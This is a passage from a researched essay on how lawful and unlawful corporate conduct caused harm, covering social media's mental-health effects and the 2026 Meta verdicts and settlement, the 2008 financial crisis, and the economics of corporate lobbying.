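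A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found even smaller effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues report that leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.04, compared with leaving for only a week. The Instagram gain seemed to come mainly from women under 25. The experiment also found little effect on political polarization.

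When one person leaves a social media platform, their friends stay, so studying individuals who quit does not show its effect on a whole community. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) measures that effect using Facebook's opening to American colleges one after another from 2004 to 2006. It compares changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job, probably because students compared themselves unfavorably with others. Facebook had no news feed for most of that period, so this is evidence against social media in general but hardly any against engagement ranking.

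People may use a platform even though they would prefer that everyone quit it, which weakens the usual defense that people choose popular products. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found that college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it. Yet users would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. These students stay on the apps in large part because they don't want to be the only ones absent, and a company that measures engagement will count their use as success.

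### The dispute over teenagers

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and self-harm that began in the early 2010s. He points to similar trends in several countries, especially among girls. Meta's own research gives his argument some support. Its researchers wrote on a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

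The slide drew on girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Meta says that on 11 other problems, including loneliness, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated in 2019 that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in 2023 that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use their phones more. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* mentions evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report higher well-being than those who don't use it.

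Small average effects don't rule out serious harm to a minority. If one teenager in twenty became worse off by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. In addition, the deactivation experiments studied adults, not teenagers. The evidence rules out the claim that social media ruins most of its users, but it is too weak to show how many teenagers are seriously harmed.

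Meta's case, like DuPont's, raises the question of what the company chose to find out. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 allege that Meta ended a project in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta says it ended the work because the method was flawed.

### The 2026 verdicts

In the first lawsuit by an individual user to reach a verdict, jurors in Los Angeles had to decide what social media had done to one woman, rather than what it does to teenagers in general. The woman, Kaley, was 20 and had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by suing over endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters, which are design features, rather than over any particular post.

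According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the defense disputed that social media had caused the plaintiff's problems, pointing to records of abuse at home and noting that her therapist had never listed social media as a factor. But she only had to show that social media was a "substantial factor" in her problems. On March 25 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and both companies have appealed.

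The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people. He rejected Meta's Section 230 defense, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*.

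*Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion. The two awards together equal less than six days of that profit. Meta said it would appeal.

The largest penalty concerned Meta's statements about Facebook and had little to do with ranking. New Mexico had sued after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, harvested Facebook users' data during the 2016 election. In September a second jury found almost 43.9 million violations, and on October 21 Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion. At $5,000 per violation, the total would have been nearly $219.5 billion, but the judge reduced the amount to about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

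Mathew relied on 26 deceptive statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, made over more than 11 years. Facebook continued to make such promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. It had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but did so for two apps out of thousands. Meta argues that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or suffered from them. Schuettler (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* that Meta's chief legal officer called the suit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". Meta's shares rose 2% after the ruling. An appeal could take years, and the judge has yet to decide whether to appoint a monitor.

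Meta had settled similar privacy complaints from 46 other states and two territories that summer for a total of $459 million. New Mexico, with about two million people, won more than 50 times as much by refusing to join the settlement. A company estimating its expected penalty could easily have been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Most cases have ended without a ruling. The second Los Angeles trial was to test the claims of two more teenagers, who had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with both around the start of jury selection, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026), which left Snap as the only defendant. Snap then settled, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on November 2. Thousands of suits are still pending.

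### The August settlement

On August 18 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. Eight days later the company settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. Florida and New Mexico did not take part, and Texas reached a separate agreement. Estimates of the total differ. PPC Land calculates a guaranteed $12.19 billion and a maximum of $17.21 billion, or about $18 billion with the Texas agreement. Meta will pay over ten years and expected to record a cost of about $10 billion, equal to two months of its 2025 profit.

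For users under 18, Meta agreed to:

- limit Facebook and Instagram to two hours a day in total, unless a parent lifts the limit;
- block both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. on the same condition, except for direct messages;
- silence most notifications during school hours;
- hide the number of likes and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- offer a feed that does not use personalized ranking.

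Meta must also get better at detecting users' ages and give an independent auditor access to its data and staff. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that the company may not make deceptive statements about its safety features.

Meta's settlement with the states leaves endless scrolling in place, and engagement ranking stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off. Few may do so, since Platformer reports evidence from the states' case that only 0.165% of teenagers switched on an optional reminder to take a break. Default settings have a much stronger effect than optional ones, so the time limit and night block, which are on by default, will probably matter more than the optional new feed. Parents and the public may never learn how well these defaults work, because the states will apparently have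 to keep the audits confidential, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

### Why Meta would pay more if its rivals agreed

Meta owes about $5 billion of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and make comparable payments to the states. Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) lists Snap among the companies that must adopt the limits. If they all do, Meta's rules also get stricter, with a one-hour limit and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

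A made-up example shows why a company might offer more money and tighter limits if its competitors are bound too. Suppose two apps each earn $10 million a year from teenagers in the evening. If only one closes at night, some of its users move to the other, so it earns $4 million and its rival earns $13 million. If both close, they earn $7 million each. Neither will close by choice, because closing alone costs $6 million. But once a court forces one of them to close, it would pay up to $3 million to have the other bound by the same rule.

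Meta makes the same point in its announcement *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), saying that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". The argument is self-serving but plausible. Judge Biedscheid accepted a version of it when he declined to impose age verification on Meta alone, which he thought would be unfair to the company.

Competition often restrains companies because customers can leave one that treats them badly, but among social media platforms it discouraged restraint. If a manager at Instagram had made the app less engaging so that teenagers would sleep, the teenagers would have spent their evenings on TikTok instead. The students who wished nobody had the app couldn't solve the problem by leaving it one at a time. A rule that binds every platform avoids both difficulties.

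The rivals have no such incentive to volunteer, since in the example the app that is still open loses $6 million by joining. The states will have to threaten them, and the clause gives the states an additional incentive of about $5 billion to do so. According to the Daily Journal, the judge who approved the deal questioned whether the condition would ever be met, because the other companies were not parties to the case.

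### The free speech objection

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for Meta but thinks the verdicts against it are dangerous. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he argues that nobody would get addicted to an Instagram with all the same features if every post were a video of paint drying. In his view, the features do harm only through the posts they deliver, so suing over design is a way of suing over content. Every search engine, forum and spam filter also makes choices about how to present what other people wrote. If each choice can lead to a lawsuit, small sites will suffer more than Meta, which can afford lawyers.

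The thought experiment proves that design needs content to do harm, but not that design adds nothing. When Guess and colleagues changed only the order of people's feeds, time on the platforms fell substantially. But this also changed which posts people saw, which supports Masnick's claim that nobody can cleanly separate design from content. His argument is strongest against liability for ranking, where the company chooses among other people's speech. It is weak against liability for notifications at 2 a.m., and has almost no force against penalties for a company's false statements about its own product.

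Kosseff objects to the settlement because he thinks the states used the threat of ruinous penalties to get restrictions they couldn't have enacted, such as hiding like counts. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, although legal experts considered that very unlikely. Checking ages also requires collecting information about adults, who have a right to speak anonymously. Kosseff argues that Meta shouldn't be able to sign away its users' rights, even though it can sign away its own.

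### General duties that arrived late

No legislature had written a rule about endless scrolling when the states and families sued. The plaintiffs relied on negligence, public nuisance and bans on deceiving consumers, all much older than the internet. Their cases are good evidence for broad legal duties, which LaCroix and Bengio favor because such duties can cover conduct that no lawmaker foresaw. If the verdicts survive, a company can't assume the lack of a statute on a harmful design protects it from liability.

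The law was also slow to act. Kaley first used YouTube in about 2012 and Instagram in about 2017. Newspapers published Meta's internal research in 2021, the states sued in 2023, and the age checks they won aren't due until 2027. Someone who was 13 when the research came out will be an adult by then. After his first victory, Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, said a courtroom can only "punish what already happened" and asked for legislation.

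The conduct falls into three legal categories. The false statements were unlawful if the New Mexico verdicts stand, and they went unpunished for years. The legality of designing features to keep children scrolling is disputed. One jury found it negligent, and the appeal is undecided. Ranking adults' feeds by engagement was lawful in 2018 and still is.

An engineer at Facebook who insisted on obeying the law would have refused to help draft the privacy promises but could still have set the weight of a comment in the ranking formula at thirty. A lawyer who had read every internal memo would probably have approved that weight, because in 2018 most courts would have used Section 230 to dismiss a suit over ranking, whatever the memos showed.

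## The 2008 financial crisis and harm from many lawful acts combined

No single company could have prevented the 2008 financial crisis, whereas Facebook could have changed its ranking formula and one company could have stopped the PFOA emissions in West Virginia. Thousands of lenders, banks, insurers and investors made decisions that often looked legal and sensible on their own but together nearly brought down the financial system. The crisis is the closest corporate example of Kolt's worry that AI agents could make individually harmless decisions that are destructive in total. But some of the conduct was fraudulent, and economists disagree about how much the fraud mattered.

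### From a mortgage to a crisis

American house prices climbed for years and peaked in 2006. Five common practices helped turn their fall into a crisis:

- In mortgage lending, a lender gives someone money to buy a house and can take the house if the payments stop. Subprime mortgages go to people with weak credit histories.
- In securitization, a bank buys thousands of mortgages, pools them, and sells investors securities that pay out whatever the borrowers pay in.
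- Credit ratings are grades for how likely a security is to pay in full, from AAA downward. The bank selling the security pays the agency that grades it.
- Short-term funding is borrowing that a firm must renew constantly, often every night, with its securities as collateral.
- In a credit default swap, one party collects regular premiums and promises to pay the other if a particular security defaults.

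A lender that sold its mortgages had little reason to care whether the borrowers could repay. *Deregulation* (Born, 2011) reports that $4 trillion in mortgage-backed securities were issued from 2003 to 2007. Its author, Brooksley Born, served on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis.

Most of these securities got the top rating, even though many of the mortgages were risky. Banks achieved this by dividing each pool into layers that took losses in order, from lowest to highest. They then bundled low layers from many pools into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and divided those into layers too.

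The safety of a CDO depends on whether the securities in it fail together. Suppose two securities each have a 10% chance of failing, and an investor loses money only if both do. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is 1%, but if they always coincide, it is 10%. The rating agencies assumed that the securities in CDOs would fail almost independently. A national fall in house prices hit all of them at once, and agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated AAA in 2006.

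### How a 3% loss destroys a bank

Subprime losses alone were too small to explain the crisis, as the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told the commission. Borrowing by financial firms made those losses much more damaging.

Suppose a bank buys $100 billion of mortgage securities with $97 billion of borrowed money and $3 billion of equity, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses first. A 3% rise in the securities' value doubles the owners' stake, but a 3% fall eliminates it, and the bank's lenders bear any further loss.

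The bank can hurt others well before it fails. If it loses $1 billion on a trade, it has $2 billion of equity left. If its lenders require equity of at least 3% of assets, it can now support only about $67 billion of assets and must sell $32 billion. If that sale lowers the price of mortgage securities by 2%, a second bank with the same holdings and debts loses $2 billion of its $3 billion in equity, although it had no part in the trade. The second bank must then sell about $65 billion of assets, which lowers the price again.

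Each sale is legal and, for the seller, prudent. The loss to other holders of the same securities is an externality, like the dead fish downstream of the chemical plant. It is uncertain how much damage forced sales did in 2008. Officials and traders whom GAO interviewed for a 2009 report disagreed about whether the sales had set off downward price spirals.

Short-term funding makes a forced sale more likely, because a nervous lender can refuse to renew an overnight loan. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion in equity and was borrowing $70 billion overnight. Its assets had reached 38 times its equity. It collapsed in March 2008, and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised it, later testified that he had believed its capital was well above the requirement. If he was right, Bear Stearns was obeying the capital rules when it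 failed.

### How banks reduced their required capital

Banks prefer to borrow because borrowing multiplies the owners' gains, so governments set a minimum for equity and similar capital. Before the crisis, the usual minimum was 8% of risk-adjusted assets. Under American rules, an AAA mortgage security counted at a fifth of its value, so a bank needed capital equal to only 1.6% of that value to hold it. Banks therefore had a strong reason to want high ratings on the securities they bought as well as those they sold.

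Banks could reduce their capital requirement further with a conduit, a separate company that bought loans and securities with money it borrowed for short periods. The conduit's assets did not appear on the bank's balance sheet, but its lenders felt safe because the bank guaranteed repayment. Under American rules from 2004, the usual type of guarantee required at most a tenth of the capital the bank would have needed to hold the assets itself. For $1 billion of ordinary loans, that meant at most $8 million instead of $80 million.

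*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that commercial banks had put $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits. Banks with less capital were more likely to structure their guarantees to reduce their capital requirements. When investors stopped lending to the conduits in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses, so the paper concludes that the conduits had concentrated risk in the banking system rather than spreading it.

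This was much like the river plant's switch to the unregulated solvent. The rule required banks to hold a minimum amount of capital against the assets on their books. Banks complied by moving assets off their books, but they kept the risk, which defeated the rule's purpose.

Some firms could also choose their supervisor. The five largest investment banks voluntarily accepted SEC supervision in 2004, partly to satisfy European regulators. In return, they could use their own models to calculate how much capital their securities subsidiaries needed. The SEC expected this to cut the requirement by about 40%. Kalemli-Özcan, Sorensen and Yesiltas (2012) found that leverage rose at investment banks before the crisis but not at the typical commercial bank.

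The mortgage lender Countrywide changed its regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, partly because it considered that agency less intrusive than the Federal Reserve. The same small agency supervised the giant insurer American International Group (AIG), a job the agency's former director compared to "a gnat on an elephant".

### The swaps that Congress left alone

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a default. In 1998 its head, Brooksley Born, asked whether it should regulate swaps, derivatives that firms traded privately instead of on an exchange. Other financial regulators objected, and Congress stopped her. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which removed most swaps from the agency's authority and prevented states from applying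 their gambling laws to them.

AIG sold protection on $79 billion of risky mortgage securities through credit default swaps. Insurers must keep reserves to pay claims, but AIG set aside none for these contracts because it never expected to pay. When the securities lost value, AIG's customers demanded collateral it didn't have. The government committed more than $180 billion to AIG because it feared that AIG's failure would bring down the firms that relied on it.

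The gambling laws mattered because someone could buy a swap on a security they did not own. Banks packaged these bets into "synthetic" CDOs, so several investors could lose money on the same mortgage. Goldman Sachs alone created and sold more than $70 billion of synthetic CDOs.

It is disputed whether the 2000 law caused this. *Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess* (Michel, 2015) rejects the idea that the swaps market was unregulated. Federal agencies did supervise many of the firms that traded swaps, including AIG. The law also didn't create the gap in oversight. No agency had overseen the private market comprehensively since it grew up in the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. But the law made the gap much harder to close, and supervising a firm is a weak substitute for a collateral rule when the supervisor doesn't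 understand the firm's contracts. Born's own account defends a position she argued for unsuccessfully in office, but AIG's failure is good evidence for that position.

### Evidence of misreporting

Everything so far could have happened without anyone lying, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) also describes deception. Banks tested samples of the mortgages they were buying and learned that many fell short of the promised standards. They sold the resulting securities anyway and left the test results out of many of the documents they gave investors.

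Only the commission's six Democratic appointees supported its conclusions, according to KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011). The four Republicans dissented, and some thought the majority's explanation was too broad. Researchers later tested the claims about mortgages using data the commission did not have.

*Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) compared what sellers told investors about individual mortgages with independent records. A common falsehood was hiding a second mortgage on the same house, which made the borrower look less indebted. Between 7% and 14% of the loans had false information about how much of the house the borrower owned, and those loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. The problem appeared at every reputable seller.

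John Griffin and Gonzalo Maturana reported a higher figure in 2016: 48.8% of securitized loans without government backing had a hidden second mortgage, an investor posing as a resident owner, an inflated appraisal, or some combination of these. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020), a review of research on fraud in the crisis, reports that about 10% of loans had hidden second mortgages and about 7% had investors posing as resident owners. At least 30 of the 48.8 percentage points must therefore come from loans whose only fault was an inflated appraisal.

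The total is less certain because Griffin and Maturana judged appraisals against a computer model's estimate, and an honest appraisal can differ from the model's estimate. Yet other research found that 45% of appraisals exactly matched the sale price, although appraisers are not supposed to aim for it. Inflated appraisals were also most common where a slightly higher value would move a loan into a better category, a pattern that honest errors would not follow.

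The banks' own admissions are stronger evidence than the statistics. Eleven banks settled with the Justice Department and, in Griffin's account, acknowledged in agreed statements of facts that misreporting was common and widely known inside the banks. Public settlements over mortgage fraud came to at least $137 billion. Griffin discloses a financial interest in this question, since he owns one company that has advised the government on such cases and another that is suing banks over mortgage fraud.

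At least one dispute reached a judgment. In 2015 a federal court in New York found that the Japanese bank Nomura had made false statements about mortgages it sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies. The court ordered Nomura and a second bank to pay $806 million, and an appeals court upheld the ruling. The law applied in the case did not require proof that anyone had meant to deceive.

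### The case for shared optimism

Even if lying was widespread, it may have contributed little to the crisis. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that nearly everyone believed house prices would keep rising, and that most of the decisions that now look foolish were reasonable given that belief. They reject the view that insiders caused the crisis by deceiving ignorant borrowers and investors.

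Their best evidence is an August 2005 forecast by analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, who estimated that subprime securities would lose about 17% if house prices fell 5% a year for three years. Prices fell about twice as fast, and the securities lost roughly 23%. The analysts understood what a crash would do to these securities, but they thought a crash was very unlikely.

In Real Estate Research's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), Willen and his coauthors also estimated how much misreporting could matter. They assumed that 15% of loans were misreported and that these were 1.6 times as likely to default. An investor who believed every figure would then underestimate defaults by 9%:

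0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.6 = 1.09.

If the investor expected 8% of the loans to default, the true figure would be 8.72%. But defaults on subprime loans made in 2006 were about 40 percentage points higher than expected, so on this estimate misreporting explains at most 0.72 of the 40 points.

Even if the assumptions are right, this understates the effect, because 0.72 is the investor's error when house prices behave as expected, and misreported loans add more defaults in a crash. If 48% of all loans defaulted and misreported loans were still 1.6 times as likely to default, about 44% would have defaulted had every loan been as good as described. Misreporting would then explain about 4 of the 40 points of unexpected defaults. It would explain about 11 if the share of loans misreported were Griffin and Maturana's 48.8% instead of 15%. In both cases, house prices would still explain most of the unexpected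 defaults.

Fraud may also have helped inflate those prices by letting buyers get loans they would not otherwise have qualified for. Griffin's review compares postcodes where the most dishonest lenders did a lot of business with those where they did little. Prices rose 61% in the first group and 26% in the second from 2003 to 2006, then fell 33% and 5% respectively from 2007 to 2010. As Griffin acknowledges, this doesn't prove that the lending caused the swings. Dishonest lenders may have been drawn to places where prices were already rising quickly.

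Bankers' personal investments support the view that they were too optimistic. Bank chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis, and lost an average of $30 million on them. Employees who worked in securitization bought houses much as other people in finance did, though Griffin objects that most of those studied were too junior to know how bad the loans were.

The two accounts are compatible. A banker who expects house prices to rise has less reason to worry about a false appraisal, because the house should cover the debt if the borrower can't pay. The evidence suggests that misreporting was common and made the crisis worse, but that the belief in rising prices mattered more.

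### Few prosecutions

The scarcity of convictions might seem to show that most of the conduct was legal. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, rejects that inference. In Rakoff (2014), in *Why Have No High-Level Executives Been Prosecuted?*, he takes no position on whether particular executives committed fraud. He points out that the Justice Department never claimed they were innocent, and he finds its reasons for not charging them weak:

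- Officials said that intent was hard to prove. Rakoff replies that banks had themselves reported a huge rise in suspected mortgage fraud, and that the law treats deliberately avoiding the truth much like knowing it.
- Officials said that the buyers were too sophisticated to rely on what sellers told them. Criminal fraud does not require proof that the buyer relied on the lie.
- Officials worried that prosecutions could damage the economy. That might apply to charging a large bank, but no bank would collapse because one of its executives went on trial.

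Rakoff suggests other explanations for the lack of prosecutions. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI moved many agents to counterterrorism, and by about 2007 only 120 agents were reviewing more than 50,000 reports of mortgage fraud. The government had encouraged some of the risky lending, which gave executives a plausible defense. Prosecutors had also grown used to settling with companies instead of building cases against individuals. After the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, by contrast, they had convicted more than 800 people.

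A corporate lawyer replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that prosecutors had tried one case over mortgage securities, against executives of a Bear Stearns hedge fund, and the jury acquitted them. The acquittal is a reason for prosecutors to be cautious, but it is weak evidence about other firms.

The commission thought some conduct deserved investigation. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2016), in *Warren Letter to DOJ IG*, reported that the commission had made 11 referrals to the Justice Department, involving nine people and 14 companies. None of them faced criminal charges. A referral reports only a suspicion, so these referrals don't establish how many crimes there were. They show that the absence of convictions is poor evidence of legality, especially since managers, as in most corporate cases, could expect the company to pay any fine.

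### The cost and the later rules

American output fell by about 4% from its peak, and employers cut about 8.7 million jobs. By the time the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported, more than 26 million people were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking. About four million families had lost their homes. Griffin cites a total cost of over $22 trillion, but that figure adds lost output to lost household wealth, and the two partly overlap.

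The main response was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, along with stricter international standards for banks. Between them, the new rules covered most of the practices behind the crisis:

| Practice before 2008 | Later American rule |
|---|---|
| Lending without checking income | Lenders must make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay |
| Selling off all the risk of a loan | Securitizers must keep 5% of the risk, with a broad exemption for standard mortgages |
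| Holding assets in conduits | Accounting rules put most conduits back on banks' balance sheets |
| Relying on overnight loans | Large banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals |
| Selling swaps without reserves | Standard swaps go through clearinghouses that collect collateral, and many others also need collateral |
| Paying for one's own rating | Agencies face closer supervision, but sellers still pay them |

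The core of this system remains in force in late 2026, but Congress and regulators have loosened it. A 2018 law exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest supervision. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in March 2023 when depositors tried to withdraw most of their money within two days. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the mortgage rules. Regulators also lowered the leverage requirement for the largest banks from April 2026, arguing that it had discouraged them from holding safe government bonds.

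### What one law-abiding bank could have prevented

Knowingly misdescribing mortgages to investors was unlawful, but most of the individuals involved went unpunished. The ratings are harder to classify, because the agencies settled and their defenders could call an optimistic model an honest opinion. Much of the careless lending was lawful. Thin equity, overnight borrowing, conduits and swaps without reserves were also lawful at the time, though later rules restricted them.

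If every firm had obeyed the law, investors would have learned how bad many of the loans were, and some of those loans would never have been made. House prices might have risen less. But one honest bank would have achieved little, because borrowers and sellers could go to its competitors. Rakoff quotes a banker who said his firm had decided to "hold our nose and start buying the product" to stay in business.

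Even if everyone had been honest, banks could legally have funded risky securities with overnight loans and 3% equity, and a fall in house prices could still have led to a run or a chain of forced sales. A bank could partly protect itself by holding more equity, but it couldn't stop other banks' sales from lowering the value of what it owned. It also had no way to find out how much risk the others had taken. A month before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, even the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking what losses Lehman's derivatives could cause.

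## How firms influence the laws that bind them

Companies help make the laws they must obey. DuPont lobbied over the 1976 act that left PFOA on the market, cigarette companies won a labelling law that later shielded them from some lawsuits, and financial firms pressed for the law that kept regulators from overseeing most swaps. This kind of lobbying is legal, so an agent that obeyed every law in force could do it too.

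### What a looser limit is worth

A binding law has a shadow price, which gives a firm a reason to try to loosen it. At the river plant, the solvent cap reduces profit by 400 a week. The manager should therefore be willing to spend up to 400 for each week without the cap, or up to 40 if the campaign to remove it has a one-in-ten chance of success.

The people downstream would lose 1,600 a week if the cap were removed, four times what the plant would gain. But if there are 800 of them, each loses only 2, too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist. The economist Mancur Olson described in 1965 how a small group with a lot at stake per member organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. A firm can therefore win, without bribing anyone, a change that does more harm than good.

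The plant has several legal ways to go about it:

- Lobbying: its staff meet legislators and argue for a higher cap.
- Campaign money: its managers donate to candidates who already dislike the cap.
- Expertise: it supplies studies and draft wording to a regulator with too few chemists.
- Hiring: it recruits the official who used to enforce the cap.
- Litigation: it asks a court to strike the cap down, as Ethyl did with the limits on lead.
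- Choice of jurisdiction: it moves to a state with no cap, or threatens to. Countrywide did something similar when it switched regulators.

### The tax holiday of 2004

Researchers can rarely measure what lobbying earns, because the benefits are usually indirect and spread over many years. A tax break in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 is an exception. American companies normally owed up to 35% in tax on foreign profits, but only when they brought the money home. The act let them do so once at 5.25%. Companies had to disclose how much they brought back, so outsiders could estimate the tax they saved.

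*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that companies lobbying for the tax holiday gained more than $220 for every $1 they spent. In total, they spent $283 million on lobbying and gained $62 billion, according to a blog post about the paper (*$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%*, 2009). The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million lobbying for the tax break and saved more than $2 billion (Christian Science Monitor, 2009).

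This calculation attributes the entire tax break to lobbying, although Congress had other reasons to act. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, Europe had imposed tariffs in response, and repealing the subsidy freed about $50 billion shortly before an election. Some companies would also have left their profits abroad rather than pay 35%, so they gained less than the full difference in tax. The figure also describes a campaign that succeeded, and Mazza himself told the Monitor that nobody knows whether such returns are normal.

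Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, made a more careful estimate. They counted only the increase in each company's political spending since the previous Congress, and tried to isolate the part aimed at the tax holiday. To separate cause from correlation, they used the ideology of the member of Congress who had historically received the most money from each company. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally needed to lobby less to get a tax cut, but that the ally's ideology did not directly affect how much money the company brought home.

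By this method, an extra $1 of lobbying was associated with about $32 in tax savings, roughly a seventh of the earlier figure. Chen and colleagues designed the method to give an upper bound. Even $32 is hard to interpret, because every company with foreign profits could use the tax holiday whether or not it had lobbied. More than fifty companies campaigned for the holiday through a single coalition, and none could get a lower rate than the others by spending more. The estimate may therefore partly reflect that companies with more to gain spent more on lobbying.

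### Lenders that lobbied before the crisis

The tax holiday shows that influence can be profitable, but it involved a tax break rather than a safety rule. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) examined a case closer to harm by matching lobbying reports with the mortgage records of almost 9,000 lenders. Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made loans about 8% larger relative to the borrower's income. As these lenders spent more on lobbying, they also sold more of their loans to others and expanded faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where lobbying lenders had grown fastest.

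Lenders that lobbied only on other financial matters did not make larger loans, so the link between lobbying and loan size isn't just due to big lenders being politically active. When states passed laws against predatory lending, lenders that did more lobbying tightened their standards more than other lenders did. One would expect this if such laws burdened them more, which would also give them more reason to keep federal rules loose.

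Igan and colleagues acknowledge that these findings don't prove that lobbying caused the risky loans. Lenders that are more willing to take risks may also lobby more. The paper reports that 93% of the bills for tighter regulation from 1999 to 2006 never became law, but this is poor evidence of influence because most bills in Congress fail. Igan and colleagues also could not establish whether the lenders wanted to exploit lax rules or sincerely believed their loans were safe. Sincere belief fits the evidence that many bankers shared the general optimism about house prices.

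### Why companies don't spend more

If a dollar of lobbying earned $220, or even $32, companies should spend far more on politics than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why they spent so little. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) returned to his question with newer figures in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Candidates, parties and organizations raised and spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. By one estimate, $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a program worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years.

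Of the 500 largest American companies, 40% had no political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects donations from a company's managers and passes them to candidates. PACs that gave to a candidate gave $1,700 on average, though the law allowed $10,000 per election cycle.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that campaign contributions buy very little influence. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress, and in about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no significant effect or appeared to move votes against the donor's interests. In their own analysis of House votes from 1978 to 1994, the effect of contributions disappeared once they compared each member only with that member's own record over time. Members voted according to their beliefs, their party and their voters. Most campaign money came from individuals, who gave about $115 each. Ansolabehere and colleagues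 consider this giving a form of participation, much like donating to charity.

This is good evidence that companies don't buy votes with campaign donations. It is much weaker evidence about lobbying, which by Igan and colleagues' count made up close to 90% of interest groups' spending on targeted political activity. Studies of votes also don't measure what happens before a vote, such as a change in a bill's wording or a decision to let the bill die. The data are also old, and since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling in 2010, companies have been free to spend as much as they like on political advertising that they don't coordinate with a candidate.

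### What would prove capture

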